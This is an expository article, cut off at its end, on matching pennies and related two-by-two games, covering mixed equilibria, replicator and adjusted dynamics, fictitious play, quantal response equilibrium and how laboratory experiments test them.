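# Matching pennies in laboratory studies of learning and evolutionary dynamics

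## What is matching pennies, and why do experimenters use it to study how choices change?

Matching pennies is a game for two players. Each secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and then both show their coins at the same time. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The game is a standard example in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Xu and Wang (2011), in *Observation of Evolutionary Velocity Field in Matching Pennies Game*, call it the simplest game in the field.

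Economists also use matching pennies in laboratory experiments. They pay people according to their results, have them play dozens or hundreds of rounds, and record how choices shift as each side reacts to the other. Some theories treat these shifts as learning by individuals, and others as the spread of successful behaviour through a population. Many of the experiments aim to tell these theories apart.

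### The rules and the payoffs

In Osborne's (2004) textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, the players bet a dollar on each play. By convention, the players are called Row and Column. Here, Row wants the coins to match and Column wants them to differ. Each cell gives Row's result first and Column's second.

| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Row: Tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

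If both players choose heads, Column loses a dollar and would have won one with tails, so Column has reason to switch. Once Column plays tails, Row does better by switching to tails too. Column then does better by going back to heads, and then Row does too, which returns the players to where they began. Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium when no player could gain by changing alone, so no pair of definite choices in matching pennies is a Nash equilibrium.

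Thinking harder about the opponent does not help, because each further step of foresight beats the last one, without end. *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory* (Zhao, 2021) illustrates this with a Conan Doyle story in which Moriarty hires a special train to catch Sherlock Holmes at Dover, and Holmes, expecting this, gets off at Canterbury. If Moriarty had foreseen that, he would have stopped at Canterbury too, and if Holmes had foreseen that stop, he would have gone on to Dover. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem by having each player choose at random, with probabilities set in advance.

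### Solving for the mixed equilibrium

Let x be the probability that Row shows heads and y the probability that Column does. Row's average result is y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 from heads and 1 − 2y from tails. Row should therefore always show heads if y is above 1/2 and always show tails if y is below 1/2. Row is willing to mix only when the two results are equal, at y = 1/2. Column's average results are 1 − 2x from heads and 2x − 1 from tails, so Column is willing to mix only at x = 1/2.

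Those two conditions give the mixed equilibrium, a pair of choice probabilities at which neither player gains by changing their own. It is the only equilibrium, because if one player chose an option with certainty, the other would have a single best reply, and, as shown above, no pair of certain choices is an equilibrium.

In equilibrium, Column's probabilities make Row indifferent between Row's two choices, and Row's probabilities make Column indifferent in the same way. This is hard to see in the symmetric game, where every probability is one half. It is easier to see when the prizes are unequal, as in one of the games Zhao tested in the laboratory, where Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right.

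| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | 800, 0 | 0, 200 |
| Row: Bottom | 0, 200 | 200, 0 |

Now x is the probability of Top and y is the probability of Left. Top gives Row 800y on average and Bottom gives 200(1 − y). These are equal when 1000y = 200, so y = 0.2. Left gives Column 200(1 − x) on average and Right gives 200x, which are equal when x = 0.5.

If Row's large prize were 200 instead of 800, the equilibrium probabilities of Top and Left would both be 0.5. Raising the prize to 800 lowers Column's probability of Left to 0.2 but leaves Row's probability of Top unchanged. If Column kept playing Left half the time, Row would switch to Top, and Column would lose as a result. Row stops favoring Top only when Left is rare enough to offset the larger prize.

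This prediction is strange, since most people would expect a player to choose Top more often when Top pays four times as much. Real subjects do show this tendency, which is called the own-payoff effect. Running the game with two different prizes for Row is therefore a sharp test, because any systematic change in Row's mix counts against the mixed equilibrium. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a design of this kind, which goes back to Goeree and Holt's 2001 experiments, with language models in place of human subjects. Row's prize for matching on Top is k times a base prize. The payoffs are set so that in equilibrium Row plays Top with probability 1/2 at every k, while Column's probability of playing Left is 1/k, which falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 as k goes from 2 to 4 to 8.

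### One person who mixes, or a group that divides

A probability of 0.2 can mean that one person chooses Left at random a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of a population always chooses Left and nobody randomises. Osborne describes a population for each role, with chance deciding which two members meet. If half of the row population always shows heads and the other half always shows tails, a column player who meets a random member faces the same odds as against one person tossing a fair coin.

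In the 800/200 game, the group version might consist of ten row players and ten column players. Five row players always choose Top, and two column players always choose Left. A row player then earns 160 on average from either choice and a column player earns 100 from either, so nobody has a reason to change, though no individual is mixing. Laboratory evidence gives this reading some support. In *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*, Bouchez and Friedman (2000) studied Hawk-Dove, a game about contests over a resource. They found that some players kept to the aggressive choice and others to the mild one, even where the group as a whole was near its mixed equilibrium.

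Under both readings, the state of play is a point (x, y) in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1, where x is the share of the row group choosing its first strategy and y is the share of the column group choosing its first. The equilibrium of the coin game is at the center of the square, (0.5, 0.5), and that of the 800/200 game is at (0.5, 0.2).

Real groups cannot occupy every point. With four people on each side, as in Xu and Wang's experiment, each share can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so there are 25 possible states. Such a group could never be at (0.5, 0.2) in a single round, though it could average that over many rounds. Two individuals who each make a definite choice are always at one of the four corners. If they move around the corners and spend equal time at each, their average state over many rounds is (0.5, 0.5). That average equals the equilibrium of the coin game, even though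 play never settles there, but it does not equal the equilibrium of the 800/200 game.

### From minimax to the laboratory

The interpretation in which one person mixes goes back to von Neumann's minimax theory. He showed that in any two-person game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mix that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. The two guarantees add up to zero, so neither player can expect more against a careful opponent. Experimenters tested whether people play this way, and Rapoport and Orwant surveyed the laboratory studies in 1962. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001), in *Does Minimax Work?*, found experimental support for the theory in zero-sum games.

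The group interpretation draws more on biology. In 1976 Richard Dawkins described a conflict between the sexes over the care of offspring. Males are either faithful or philandering, and females are either coy, insisting on a long courtship, or fast. Dawkins supposed that a child is worth 15 to each parent, that raising it costs 20 in all, and that a long courtship costs each partner 3. Faithful males share the cost of raising the child, while philanderers refuse a long courtship and leave the female to raise the child alone. The payoffs follow, with the male's first.

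| | Female: Coy | Female: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Male: Faithful | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Male: Philanderer | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

When females are coy, males do better to be faithful (2 against 0). When males are faithful, females do better to be fast (5 against 2), as *Non-Payoff Monotonic Dynamics in an Evolutionary Game of Courtship* (2015) also explains. When females are fast, males do better to philander (15 against 5), and when males philander, females do better to be coy (0 against −5). This is the same cycle as in matching pennies. The indifference calculation puts the equilibrium at five eighths of males faithful and five sixths of females coy. No animal has to randomize, because natural selection changes the shares. The game is usually called the battle of the sexes, but Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, warns that biologists and economists use that name for two quite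 different games. The economists' version, about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree on where, has no such cycle.

Friedman's article applied the population view to economics, with learning and imitation in place of genes. It opens with a market in which buyers choose whether to inspect goods and sellers choose whether to cheat. When sellers are honest, inspecting wastes effort, so buyers stop. Cheating then becomes profitable, which leads buyers to inspect again, and inspection makes honesty the better choice. Friedman then ran laboratory experiments on evolutionary games, and *Equilibrium in Evolutionary Games* (1996) reports 26 sessions with 6 to 24 players each. Xu and Wang studied matching pennies after an earlier experiment on coyness and philandering.

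### Why this game suits the study of adjustment

In *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, Mailath (1997) separates the question of whether people reach an equilibrium from the question of which one they reach. The second question arises when a game has several equilibria, as in Mailath's example of a team whose output depends on whoever works least. Each worker gets 3 if everyone takes it easy and 5, net of effort, if everyone works hard, but a worker who works hard gets 0 if even one other person slacks. Everyone working hard and everyone taking it easy are both equilibria. If a laboratory group ends up at one of them, the result may reflect how people adjust, or only the beliefs they arrived with. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so a group's starting point cannot affect which equilibrium it should reach.

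Players need not play a game's only equilibrium, though. Mailath notes that it may give each player no more than they could have guaranteed themselves, while exposing them to risk. In the 800/200 game, a row player who chooses Top with probability 0.2 gets 160 on average whatever Column does. The equilibrium mix of one half also brings 160 if Column plays Left a fifth of the time, but only 100 if Column never plays Left. Column could likewise guarantee 100 on average by playing Left half the time. Zhao chose the games partly so that the safe mix and the equilibrium would give different predictions. In the coin game, von Neumann's safe mix is also the equilibrium.

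Matching pennies also gives players no reason to cooperate, because its payoffs always sum to zero and no arrangement can leave both better off. In other games, cooperation can make the results harder to interpret. Bouchez and Friedman report that players in groups of fewer than six were much more willing to give up money now for the sake of the group, perhaps in the hope of being repaid later. Such a tacit bargain can look like slow learning.

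With unequal prizes, the payoffs no longer have a constant sum, so two people who play each other repeatedly could both gain by cooperating. They could agree that Row always plays Top and Column plays Left in four rounds out of ten. Row would then average 320 and Column 120, against 160 and 100 in equilibrium. The agreement is fragile, because Column could cheat by playing Right every time. Zhao describes cooperation in games of this family as infeasible, which is right for strangers who meet once, because Column earns nothing in the cell that pays Row 800. Since repeated opponents could cooperate, experimenters have a reason to keep changing people's opponents.

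The remaining advantage of matching pennies is that choices can move in cycles. The game needs two groups, since one side has to want a match and the other a mismatch. The share choosing the first strategy in each group together mark a point in a square, where there is room to go round. In a single group whose members play one another with two strategies, the state is only one number. If that share changes smoothly and its direction depends only on its present value, it cannot rise through 0.4 and later fall back through 0.4, because the rule gives only one direction at 0.4. It must head steadily towards a resting point. If people change in jumps from round to round, though, the share can overshoot and hop back and forth.

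The number of populations can change the outcome even when the payoffs stay the same. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had people play Hawk-Dove in continuous time. When everyone belonged to one population, play came close to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. When the same players were split into two populations with the same payoff table, play moved towards an equilibrium in which one side earned much more than the other.

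### How the experiments run

A round is one simultaneous choice by everyone, followed by payment and usually some information about the result. A session is one sitting with one set of people. Zhao's sessions lasted about 90 minutes, including 60 minutes of play, and paid participants an average of $17 each. Words like "period" have different meanings in different studies. Bouchez and Friedman use it for a single round, while Zhao's periods contain many choices.

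The number of independent groups matters most for statistics. People in a group respond to one another, so even a thousand rounds from one group count as only one independent history. Xu and Wang ran 12 sessions of 300 rounds with eight people in each, which gives them 12 independent histories. The winner of each match earned 5 and the loser 0, so nobody could lose money, and the equilibrium is the same as with payoffs of +1 and −1. Selten and Chmura collected a much larger data set. According to *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (2012), they used twelve games of the matching-pennies type and 864 people in 108 groups. Each group had four players on each side and played for 200 rounds.

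Experimenters also choose how to match players, commonly in one of three ways. With fixed pairs, the same two people play each other throughout, so they can develop reputations and reach bargains like the one above. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* treats fixed pairs as closer to repeated games than to evolutionary ones. Under random pairwise matching, the computer draws each player a new opponent from the other group. Selten and Chmura's players got a new opponent every round. Zhao's got one only at the start of each 90-second period, so in the version with a choice every six seconds, they made fifteen choices against the same person. Under mean matching, each player receives the average payoff from playing against every member of the other group.

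If two of five column players choose Left in the 800/200 game, Top pays 320 on average and Bottom pays 120. Under mean matching, a row player who chose Top receives 320. Under random pairwise matching, the same player receives 800 with probability two fifths and nothing with probability three fifths, so the better choice looks like a mistake more often than not.

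## What do the payoffs imply about movement around the equilibrium?

At any state (x, y), the payoffs determine which choice currently earns more in each group. If people drift toward that choice, however slowly, the state moves around the equilibrium, always in the same direction. This assumption doesn't determine whether the state also moves closer to the equilibrium, moves out toward the edges of the square or stays at the same distance. Theories of learning and evolution differ on this, largely because they make different assumptions about how fast each group reacts.

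### Two lines and four rectangles

In Xu and Wang's version of the game, a win pays 5 and a loss pays 0. Let x and y again be the shares of the row and column groups that show heads. A row player earns 5y on average from heads and 5(1 − y) from tails. Heads therefore earns 10y − 5 more than tails, and row players are indifferent along the line y = 1/2. A column player earns 5(1 − x) on average from heads and 5x from tails, a difference of 5 − 10x, so column players are indifferent along the line x = 1/2. The two lines cross at the equilibrium and divide the square into four rectangles.

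| State | Row group | Column group | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x above 1/2, y above 1/2 | Heads earns more, x rises | Tails earns more, y falls | Right and down |
| x above 1/2, y below 1/2 | Tails earns more, x falls | Tails earns more, y falls | Left and down |
| x below 1/2, y below 1/2 | Tails earns more, x falls | Heads earns more, y rises | Left and up |
| x below 1/2, y above 1/2 | Heads earns more, x rises | Heads earns more, y rises | Right and up |

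The state passes from each rectangle into the one on the next row of the table, and from the last back to the first. On a graph with x on the horizontal axis, it moves clockwise. It cannot stop partway through a rectangle, because both groups still have a better choice. It also cannot move straight to the equilibrium, because in every rectangle one group is moving away from its equilibrium share.

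Any adjustment rule under which the choice with the higher payoff gains share is a sign-preserving dynamic. Friedman proposed the same condition for economic models and called such rules compatible with the payoffs. In Friedman's market the state moves counterclockwise, because buyers, who are on the horizontal axis, gain from inspecting when honesty is rare. Swapping the two roles only reverses the rotation. Unequal prizes do not change its direction. In the 800/200 game from the previous section, the lines are at y = 0.2 and x = 0.5, so the rectangles have different sizes, but the arrows in them point the same way as with equal prizes.

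When x and y are both above one half, x is rising away from its equilibrium share while y is falling toward its own. Whether the state ends up nearer the equilibrium depends on which group moves faster. Most coins match in this rectangle, so the row group is winning, and it is also the group moving away. In the other three rectangles, too, the winning group moves away from its equilibrium share and the losing group moves toward its own. The state should therefore move inward under a rule that makes losers react faster than winners, and outward if winners react faster.

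### Replicator dynamics keeps its distance

Biologists introduced replicator dynamics as a model of natural selection. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over its group's average. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) explains that people who imitate one another can produce the same equation. This happens if each person occasionally looks at a randomly chosen member of the same group and, if that member's strategy earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.

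In the row group, the average payoff is x times the payoff of heads plus (1 − x) times the payoff of tails. The payoff of heads minus this average is (1 − x)(10y − 5), and multiplying that difference by the share x gives x′, the rate of change of x. The same steps give y′ for the column group.

x′ = x(1 − x)(10y − 5)

y′ = y(1 − y)(5 − 10x)

The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the group is evenly split and shrinks toward zero as x approaches 0 or 1, where few players are left to copy or to convert.

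To find out whether paths close in, take the quantity

H = ln[x(1 − x)] + ln[y(1 − y)]

and ask how it changes as the state moves. The first term changes at the rate (1 − 2x)x′/[x(1 − x)], which is (1 − 2x)(10y − 5). The second changes at the rate (1 − 2y)(5 − 10x). Both expressions have the size of 5(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y), with opposite signs, so they cancel at every point. H therefore never changes along a path. It is highest at the center of the square and falls without limit toward the edges, and its contour lines are closed loops around the center. Each path must stay on one loop and repeat it forever.

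A state that starts at (0.8, 0.5), for example, has x(1 − x)y(1 − y) = 0.04. It moves to (0.5, 0.2), then (0.2, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.8) and back. The loop bulges toward the corners, passing through about (0.72, 0.28) between the first two points. Game theorists call this neutral stability, meaning that a push to a different loop neither dies out nor grows. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, gives the constant quantity for any two-by-two game of this kind. For the 800/200 game it is ln x + ln(1 − x) + ln y + 4 ln(1 − y), and the loops are lopsided ovals around (0.5, 0.2). Hofbauer compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid, which can circulate around a point but cannot converge on it.

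Loops also arise outside replicator dynamics. Friedman imagines buyers who each trade once. Each sees what one earlier buyer chose and, with a small probability, also learns how that purchase turned out. A buyer who learns the outcome can infer what the seller did and choose the best reply to it, while a buyer who does not copies the earlier choice. The share of buyers who inspect then changes at a rate proportional to the gap between y and one half, without the factor x(1 − x) found in replicator dynamics. If sellers behave the same way, the paths are circles. A circle too big for the square runs into an edge, where one choice dies out in finite time, whereas under replicator dynamics a choice can become very rare but never disappears.

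### How fast the state turns, and where it is on average

Let u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2 be the deviations from equilibrium. Very close to the equilibrium, replicator dynamics reduces to u′ = 2.5v and v′ = −2.5u, whose eigenvalues are ±2.5i. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of turning. Here the real part is zero, so the distance stays constant in these simplified equations. The state turns through 2.5 radians per unit of time, which is 2.5/2π, or about 0.40, full turns. Larger loops take longer, because change slows down near the edges.

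The theory can predict how the speed should differ between games that people play under the same conditions, but it cannot predict the speed per round, because it gives no way to convert its unit of time into rounds of the experiment. Under replicator dynamics, doubling every prize doubles the speed, and raising only the row player's prize from 200 to 800 makes the state turn about 26 percent faster. *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* predicts between 0.14 and 0.42 turns per unit of time for Selten and Chmura's twelve games under replicator dynamics, a threefold difference.

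The average position over a full turn is easier to determine. Dividing the equation for x′ by x(1 − x) gives the rate of change of ln[x/(1 − x)], the log odds of heads, which is 10y − 5. Since x returns to its starting value after a full turn, this rate must average zero, so y averages 1/2. The equation for y′ gives the same result for x. In the 800/200 game the rate is 1000y − 200, so y averages 0.2 whatever the shape of the loop. A group that circles forever therefore has the mixed equilibrium as its time average, and an experimenter who looks only at session averages could not distinguish it from a group that had settled there.

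Circling does not lower the groups' average payoffs either. The growth rate of heads is its payoff minus the group's average payoff, and this growth adds up to zero over a full cycle. The row group therefore earns the same average payoff as heads, 5 × 1/2 = 2.5, which is also its equilibrium payoff. A group as a whole has no loss to learn from, though a person who spotted the cycle and responded to the next state instead of the last one could earn more.

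### Small changes in the rule turn loops into spirals

In 1982 the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a variant of the equations, now known as adjusted replicator dynamics, that divides each group's payoff advantage by the group's average payoff. An advantage of 1 therefore has a larger effect in a group that earns 2 than in one that earns 20. The division doesn't change the sign of the advantage, so the direction of rotation stays the same.

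In the game that pays 5 to the winner, let p be the share of meetings in which the coins match, p = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). The row group's average payoff is 5p and the column group's is 5(1 − p). When the two terms in the rate of change of H are divided by these averages, they no longer cancel, and what remains is

(2p − 1)²/[p(1 − p)]

The rate of change of H is never negative, and it is zero only where half of the coins match, that is, on the two indifference lines. The state crosses those lines without stopping, so H keeps rising. Since H is highest at the center, the state spirals inward. Dividing by average payoffs makes the losing group react faster because its average is lower, and that group is the one moving toward its equilibrium share.

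If the rule multiplied by the average payoff instead, so that the more successful group reacted faster, the rate of change of H would be −25(2p − 1)². This is never positive, so the state would spiral outward. Hofbauer notes that, depending on the multiplier, the equilibrium can attract every path or repel almost all of them to the boundary. All these rules use the same payoffs and move the state clockwise.

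The difference does not show up in the eigenvalues. Under adjusted replicator dynamics in this game they are ±i, with a real part of zero, just as under replicator dynamics. Hofbauer shows more generally that for any smooth rule that gives strategies with higher payoffs higher growth rates, the eigenvalues at a mixed equilibrium are a multiple of those under replicator dynamics. When the real part is zero, whether the state loops or spirals depends on terms that vanish near the equilibrium, so any spiral is slow. By a rough calculation, a state that starts 0.2 from the center under adjusted replicator dynamics needs about six turns to get within 0.1 of it, and about 24 more to get within 0.05.

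Hofbauer's result implies an inward spiral for adjusted replicator dynamics in constant-sum games, which make up half of the twelve games in *Periodic frequencies*. The paper overlooks this, calculating purely imaginary eigenvalues for both rules and concluding that both predict closed loops of constant radius. The mistake may matter little in practice. In the quickest game, groups completed about twelve net turns in 200 rounds, and with four people on each side, one person's switch moves a share by 0.25. An experiment of that size could hardly detect such a gentle spiral.

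Adjusted replicator dynamics predicts that play circles the equilibrium about seven times as fast in the fastest of the twelve games as in the slowest, compared with three times under replicator dynamics. Selten and Chmura built their games in pairs with the same equilibrium. The second game in each pair adds a bonus to a player's payoff that depends only on the opponent's choice. The bonus doesn't change a player's reason to prefer one choice over the other, so replicator dynamics predicts the same speed for both games. But it raises average payoffs, so adjusted replicator dynamics predicts slower movement in the game with the bonus.

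Other plausible changes also move the state toward the center. If a fraction m of each group per unit of time ignores the payoffs and tosses a coin, the eigenvalues under replicator dynamics become −m ± 2.5i. With m = 0.05, the distance from the center shrinks by about 12 percent per cycle, far faster than under adjusted replicator dynamics. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the equilibrium of such games also becomes stable when imitators observe two or more other people instead of one, and that the imitation rule approaches Maynard Smith's as the number observed grows. Friedman adds that the center becomes stable if buyers who inspect tie up the sellers, slightly lowering other buyers' payoffs, and sellers have a similar effect on one another.

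### Playing in rounds

The equations so far describe continuous change, but most experiments proceed in rounds. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a round-by-round version of replicator dynamics. A strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by (its payoff + c)/(the group's average payoff + c), where the constant c is a background payoff that everyone receives. A larger c makes the steps smaller.

With c = 7.5, near the center of the coin game, the deviation u increases by 0.25v each round and the deviation v decreases by 0.25u. The eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.25i. Each round multiplies the distance from the center by their modulus, or size, which is √(1 + 0.25²), about 1.03. The state therefore moves about 3 percent farther out each round while turning about 14 degrees. A full turn takes about 26 rounds, over which the distance more than doubles. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never stop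 it, because the modulus is always above 1. Similarly, a person who walks around a circular track by taking straight steps along the tangent ends each step slightly outside the track.

The spiral ends up near the edges, where each group spends long stretches almost unanimous, and the time average there can differ from the equilibrium. In the coin game, symmetry keeps the average at one half. In the 800/200 game with c = 200, a round in which nearly all column players choose Left raises the log odds of Top about 2.3 times as much as a round in which nearly all choose Right lowers them. In continuous time the ratio would be four. The gains and losses therefore cancel when column players choose Left about 30 percent of the time, rather than the equilibrium 20 percent.

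The outward drift occurs because both groups adjust at the same time. Hofbauer proposes a version in which the row group first adjusts to the column group's current shares, and the column group then adjusts to the row group's new shares. The modulus is then exactly 1, and in Hofbauer's simulations of the courtship game the states seemed to lie on smooth closed curves, as they do in continuous time. So whether people act simultaneously or in turn can determine whether a cycle grows.

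Steps that get smaller over time have a similar effect. The outward push of each step is proportional to the square of its size, so if steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds played, the total push stays finite. Steps naturally shrink this way for people who learn from the whole record of past play, since each new round adds less to what they already know.

### Best replies to past play

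The oldest learning model for games is fictitious play, a form of belief learning that George Brown proposed around 1950 as a way to compute equilibria. Each player assumes that the opponent will choose heads with the same frequency as in past rounds, and plays the best reply to that forecast. In this model, x and y are the frequencies of heads in the two players' past choices, and the step in round t is about 1/t.

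Suppose that both frequencies are 0.7. The row player, who wants to match, plays heads, and the column player plays tails. If the steps are very small, the record moves in a straight line toward (1, 0) until it reaches y = 1/2 at x = 0.79. The row player then switches to tails, and the record turns toward (0, 0). It crosses x = 1/2 at y = 0.32, turns toward (0, 1), and crosses y = 1/2 again at x = 0.37. The three crossings are 0.29, 0.18 and 0.13 from the center. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that in the continuous version the quantity |1 − 2x| + |1 − 2y|, twice the distance from the center measured along the two axes, falls at a rate equal to its own size.

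Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play the frequencies of the players' choices converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum game, and Koichi Miyasawa proved the same for two-by-two games in 1961. The choices themselves do not converge. Each player always plays a definite best reply, so the pair keeps visiting the four corners in the same order. Hopkins (1995), in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation*, points out that these cycles get longer. The players' forecasts become right on average but remain predictably wrong from one round to the next. An attentive opponent could exploit this, but fictitious play does not include such an opponent.

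A population can also follow this path. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a group in which one new player joins at each step, chooses the best reply to the current state, and keeps that choice forever. Here x and y are actual shares of people, so behavior itself converges even though nobody ever mixes.

### Noisy best replies and quantal response equilibrium

A person who plays exact best replies jumps from always heads to always tails when y moves from 0.501 to 0.499. Economists often replace the jump with the logit rule, under which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its payoff). If β is zero, people choose at random. As β grows, they become more likely to pick the better choice, and in the limit they always do. The rule can be derived by assuming either that each person's payoffs vary slightly from round to round in a way that others cannot see, or that keeping to an extreme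 mix takes effort. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, suggest that a player of matching pennies would probably find it easier to mix evenly than to choose one side once in 999 times.

A quantal response equilibrium is a state in which each group's shares are the noisy replies to the other group's shares. Players choose better-paying strategies more often, but not always. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the term in 1995. In the coin game it is (0.5, 0.5) for every β, because at that point the two choices pay the same. It differs from the mixed equilibrium once the prizes are unequal. In the 800/200 game, with payoffs counted in hundreds, it satisfies

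x = 1/(1 + exp[−β(10y − 2)])

y = 1/(1 + exp[−β(2 − 4x)])

The quantal response equilibrium is about (0.72, 0.29) for β = 1 and about (0.57, 0.21) for β = 5. As β grows, it approaches the mixed equilibrium at (0.5, 0.2). At moderate noise, the row group plays Top more than half the time because players make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is called the own-payoff effect. The next section covers whether quantal response equilibrium fits people's choices better than rival models.

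If people gradually adopt noisy best replies, x′ is the noisy reply to y, minus x, and y′ is the noisy reply to x, minus y. Near the center of the coin game, this gives u′ = −u + kv and v′ = −v − ku, with k = 2.5β. The eigenvalues are −1 ± ki, so the state spirals inward. On each turn it loses about 92 percent of its distance from the center when β = 1 but only about 22 percent when β = 10, so more precise players circle for longer. The negative real part comes from the −x and −y terms, which pull each group back toward its noisy reply. Because of this pull, the rule is not sign-preserving. Even if heads pays slightly more, the share of heads falls when the group already plays it more often than in its noisy reply.

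Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that the inward spiral is not specific to the logit form or the coin game. Their theorem covers every two-player game that is a rescaled zero-sum game, meaning one that becomes zero-sum after changes that don't affect either player's incentives. These changes are multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding to a player's payoffs an amount that depends only on the opponent's choice. The 800/200 game becomes zero-sum if we multiply Column's payoffs by 2.5, then subtract 300 from Column whenever Row plays Top, 500 from Row whenever Column plays Left, and 200 from Row whenever Column plays Right. The resulting payoffs are as follows, with Row's first.

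| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | 300, −300 | −200, 200 |
| Row: Bottom | −500, 500 | 0, 0 |

The same can be done for every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed. In all of them, noisy best replies lead from any starting point to a single resting point, the quantal response equilibrium. The proof tracks the total amount that the two groups could still gain by moving from their present mixes to their noisy best replies. Because the rescaled game is zero-sum, the effects of each group's movement on the other's possible gain cancel out. The remaining change comes from the noise terms and is always negative, so the total falls until it reaches zero. Hofbauer and Hopkins also prove that in any game that is not a rescaled zero-sum game, at least one form of noise makes a mixed equilibrium unstable. This does not apply to games of the matching-pennies type,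 which are all rescaled zero-sum games.

### When do individuals add up to a moving group?

The replicator equations describe groups, but a laboratory session consists of individuals who each remember past rounds. Hopkins found that when many people learn at once, the outcome depends on how much they differ. In Hopkins's example, two people each earn 0.5 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Each keeps a score for both options, adding what that option would have earned in each round, and plays the option with the higher score. If both start with a score of 0.25 for the first option and 0 for the second, both choose the first option and earn nothing. They then switch back and forth together forever. A large population that starts with those same scores behaves in the same way. But if the scores for the first option are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the population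 switches after the first round, which puts the group at its mixed equilibrium.

With beliefs spread out in this way and random opponents from a large population, only people who are nearly indifferent switch at any moment. Hopkins shows that a group's rate of change is the payoff advantage of the better choice multiplied by the density of people at the point of indifference. If that density is constant, the result is Friedman's linear rule with its circular paths. If it equals x(1 − x), the result is replicator dynamics. Any other density gives some other sign-preserving rule. When the row and column groups' beliefs differ, their densities differ, and so do their speeds. The amplitude of the cycle depends on these speeds.

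Reinforcement learning, in which people choose more often what has paid them well in the past, gives a similar result when added up across a group. In Hopkins's model, each person starts with a weight on each option, adds any payoff to the weight of the option that earned it, and chooses in proportion to the weights. If a person plays heads with probability q, the group's speed depends on the average of q(1 − q) across the group. When everybody has q = 1/2, that average is 0.25. When half of the people have q = 0.2 and the other half q = 0.8, the group's share of heads is still one half, but the average is 0.16, so the group reacts about a third more slowly. Two groups at the same point in the square can therefore move at different speeds, so no equation in x and y alone can describe their movement exactly.

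Hopkins used this result to reinterpret Vincent Crawford's 1985 finding that all mixed equilibria are unstable when individuals adjust their own probabilities toward whatever pays more. Crawford's equilibrium required every person to play the equilibrium mix, and people drift away from that. But the group's average can still approach the mix, with some people mostly choosing one option and some mostly the other. Hopkins proved this for games within a single population whose equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small number of people who behave differently cannot establish themselves permanently.

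That reassurance does not apply to matching pennies. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that games between two separate groups have no evolutionarily stable mixed equilibrium. Hopkins finds that in such games the eigenvalues for all the group rules in this class have the same character as those for replicator dynamics. In matching pennies their real part is zero, so aggregating over individuals does not settle whether the cycle shrinks or grows. Hopkins's aggregate rules also include a continuous-time form of fictitious play, so differences in beliefs across a group do not guarantee convergence, even though the frequencies of past choices would converge if two people played fictitious play.

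Results for pairs of individuals depend on noise and on how quickly the steps shrink. Zhao lists Crawford and Dale Stahl, who wrote in 1988, among those who showed that the dynamics they favored generally fail to converge in asymmetric matching pennies. The positive convergence results come from models with randomness. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, rebuilt fictitious play on John Harsanyi's idea that small private shocks affect each player's payoffs. A player who always picks the better option given these shocks looks random to an opponent who cannot see them, so choices as well as beliefs can approach a mixture. Zhao credits them with proving convergence in games of the matching-pennies type. Kaniovski and Young (1995), in *Learning dynamics in games with stochastic perturbations*, allowed for incomplete information about the opponent's past choices, varying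 payoffs and unexplained mistakes. They proved that play in two-by-two games almost surely ends up close to a stable equilibrium, whether pure or mixed. According to Zhao, Hopkins showed in 2002 that noisy fictitious play and a noisy form of reinforcement learning both converge to quantal response equilibrium, so the two models can reach the same equilibrium by different paths.

All these convergence results need steps that shrink toward zero. Zhao points out that without them, a finite group can at best fluctuate near a mixed equilibrium without settling there. With four people on each side, some movement occurs in nearly every round, so an experimenter has to distinguish systematic rotation from chance. The table lists what the main rules predict for the kind of game experimenters use.

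| Rule | Predicted path | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics, continuous time | Closed loop of constant amplitude | Mixed equilibrium, over each full turn |
| Adjusted replicator dynamics, continuous time, constant-sum game | Slow inward spiral | Mixed equilibrium |
| Replicator dynamics, fixed steps, both groups at once | Outward spiral toward the edges | One half in the coin game, but can miss the equilibrium when prizes are unequal |
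| Fictitious play | Past frequencies spiral inward while choices keep cycling through the corners | Mixed equilibrium |
| Logit best reply, continuous time | Damped spiral | Quantal response equilibrium |

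## How close is average play to the mixed equilibrium?

The rules in the previous section predict different paths of play, and some also predict different averages when the prizes are unequal. In most games with unequal prizes, average play differs from the mixed equilibrium, usually because people favor an option that offers them a large prize and their opponents don't adjust as much as the equilibrium requires.

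### Raising one player's prize

The main early evidence comes from *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria* (Ochs, 1995). Ochs changed one number, X, in the following game.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
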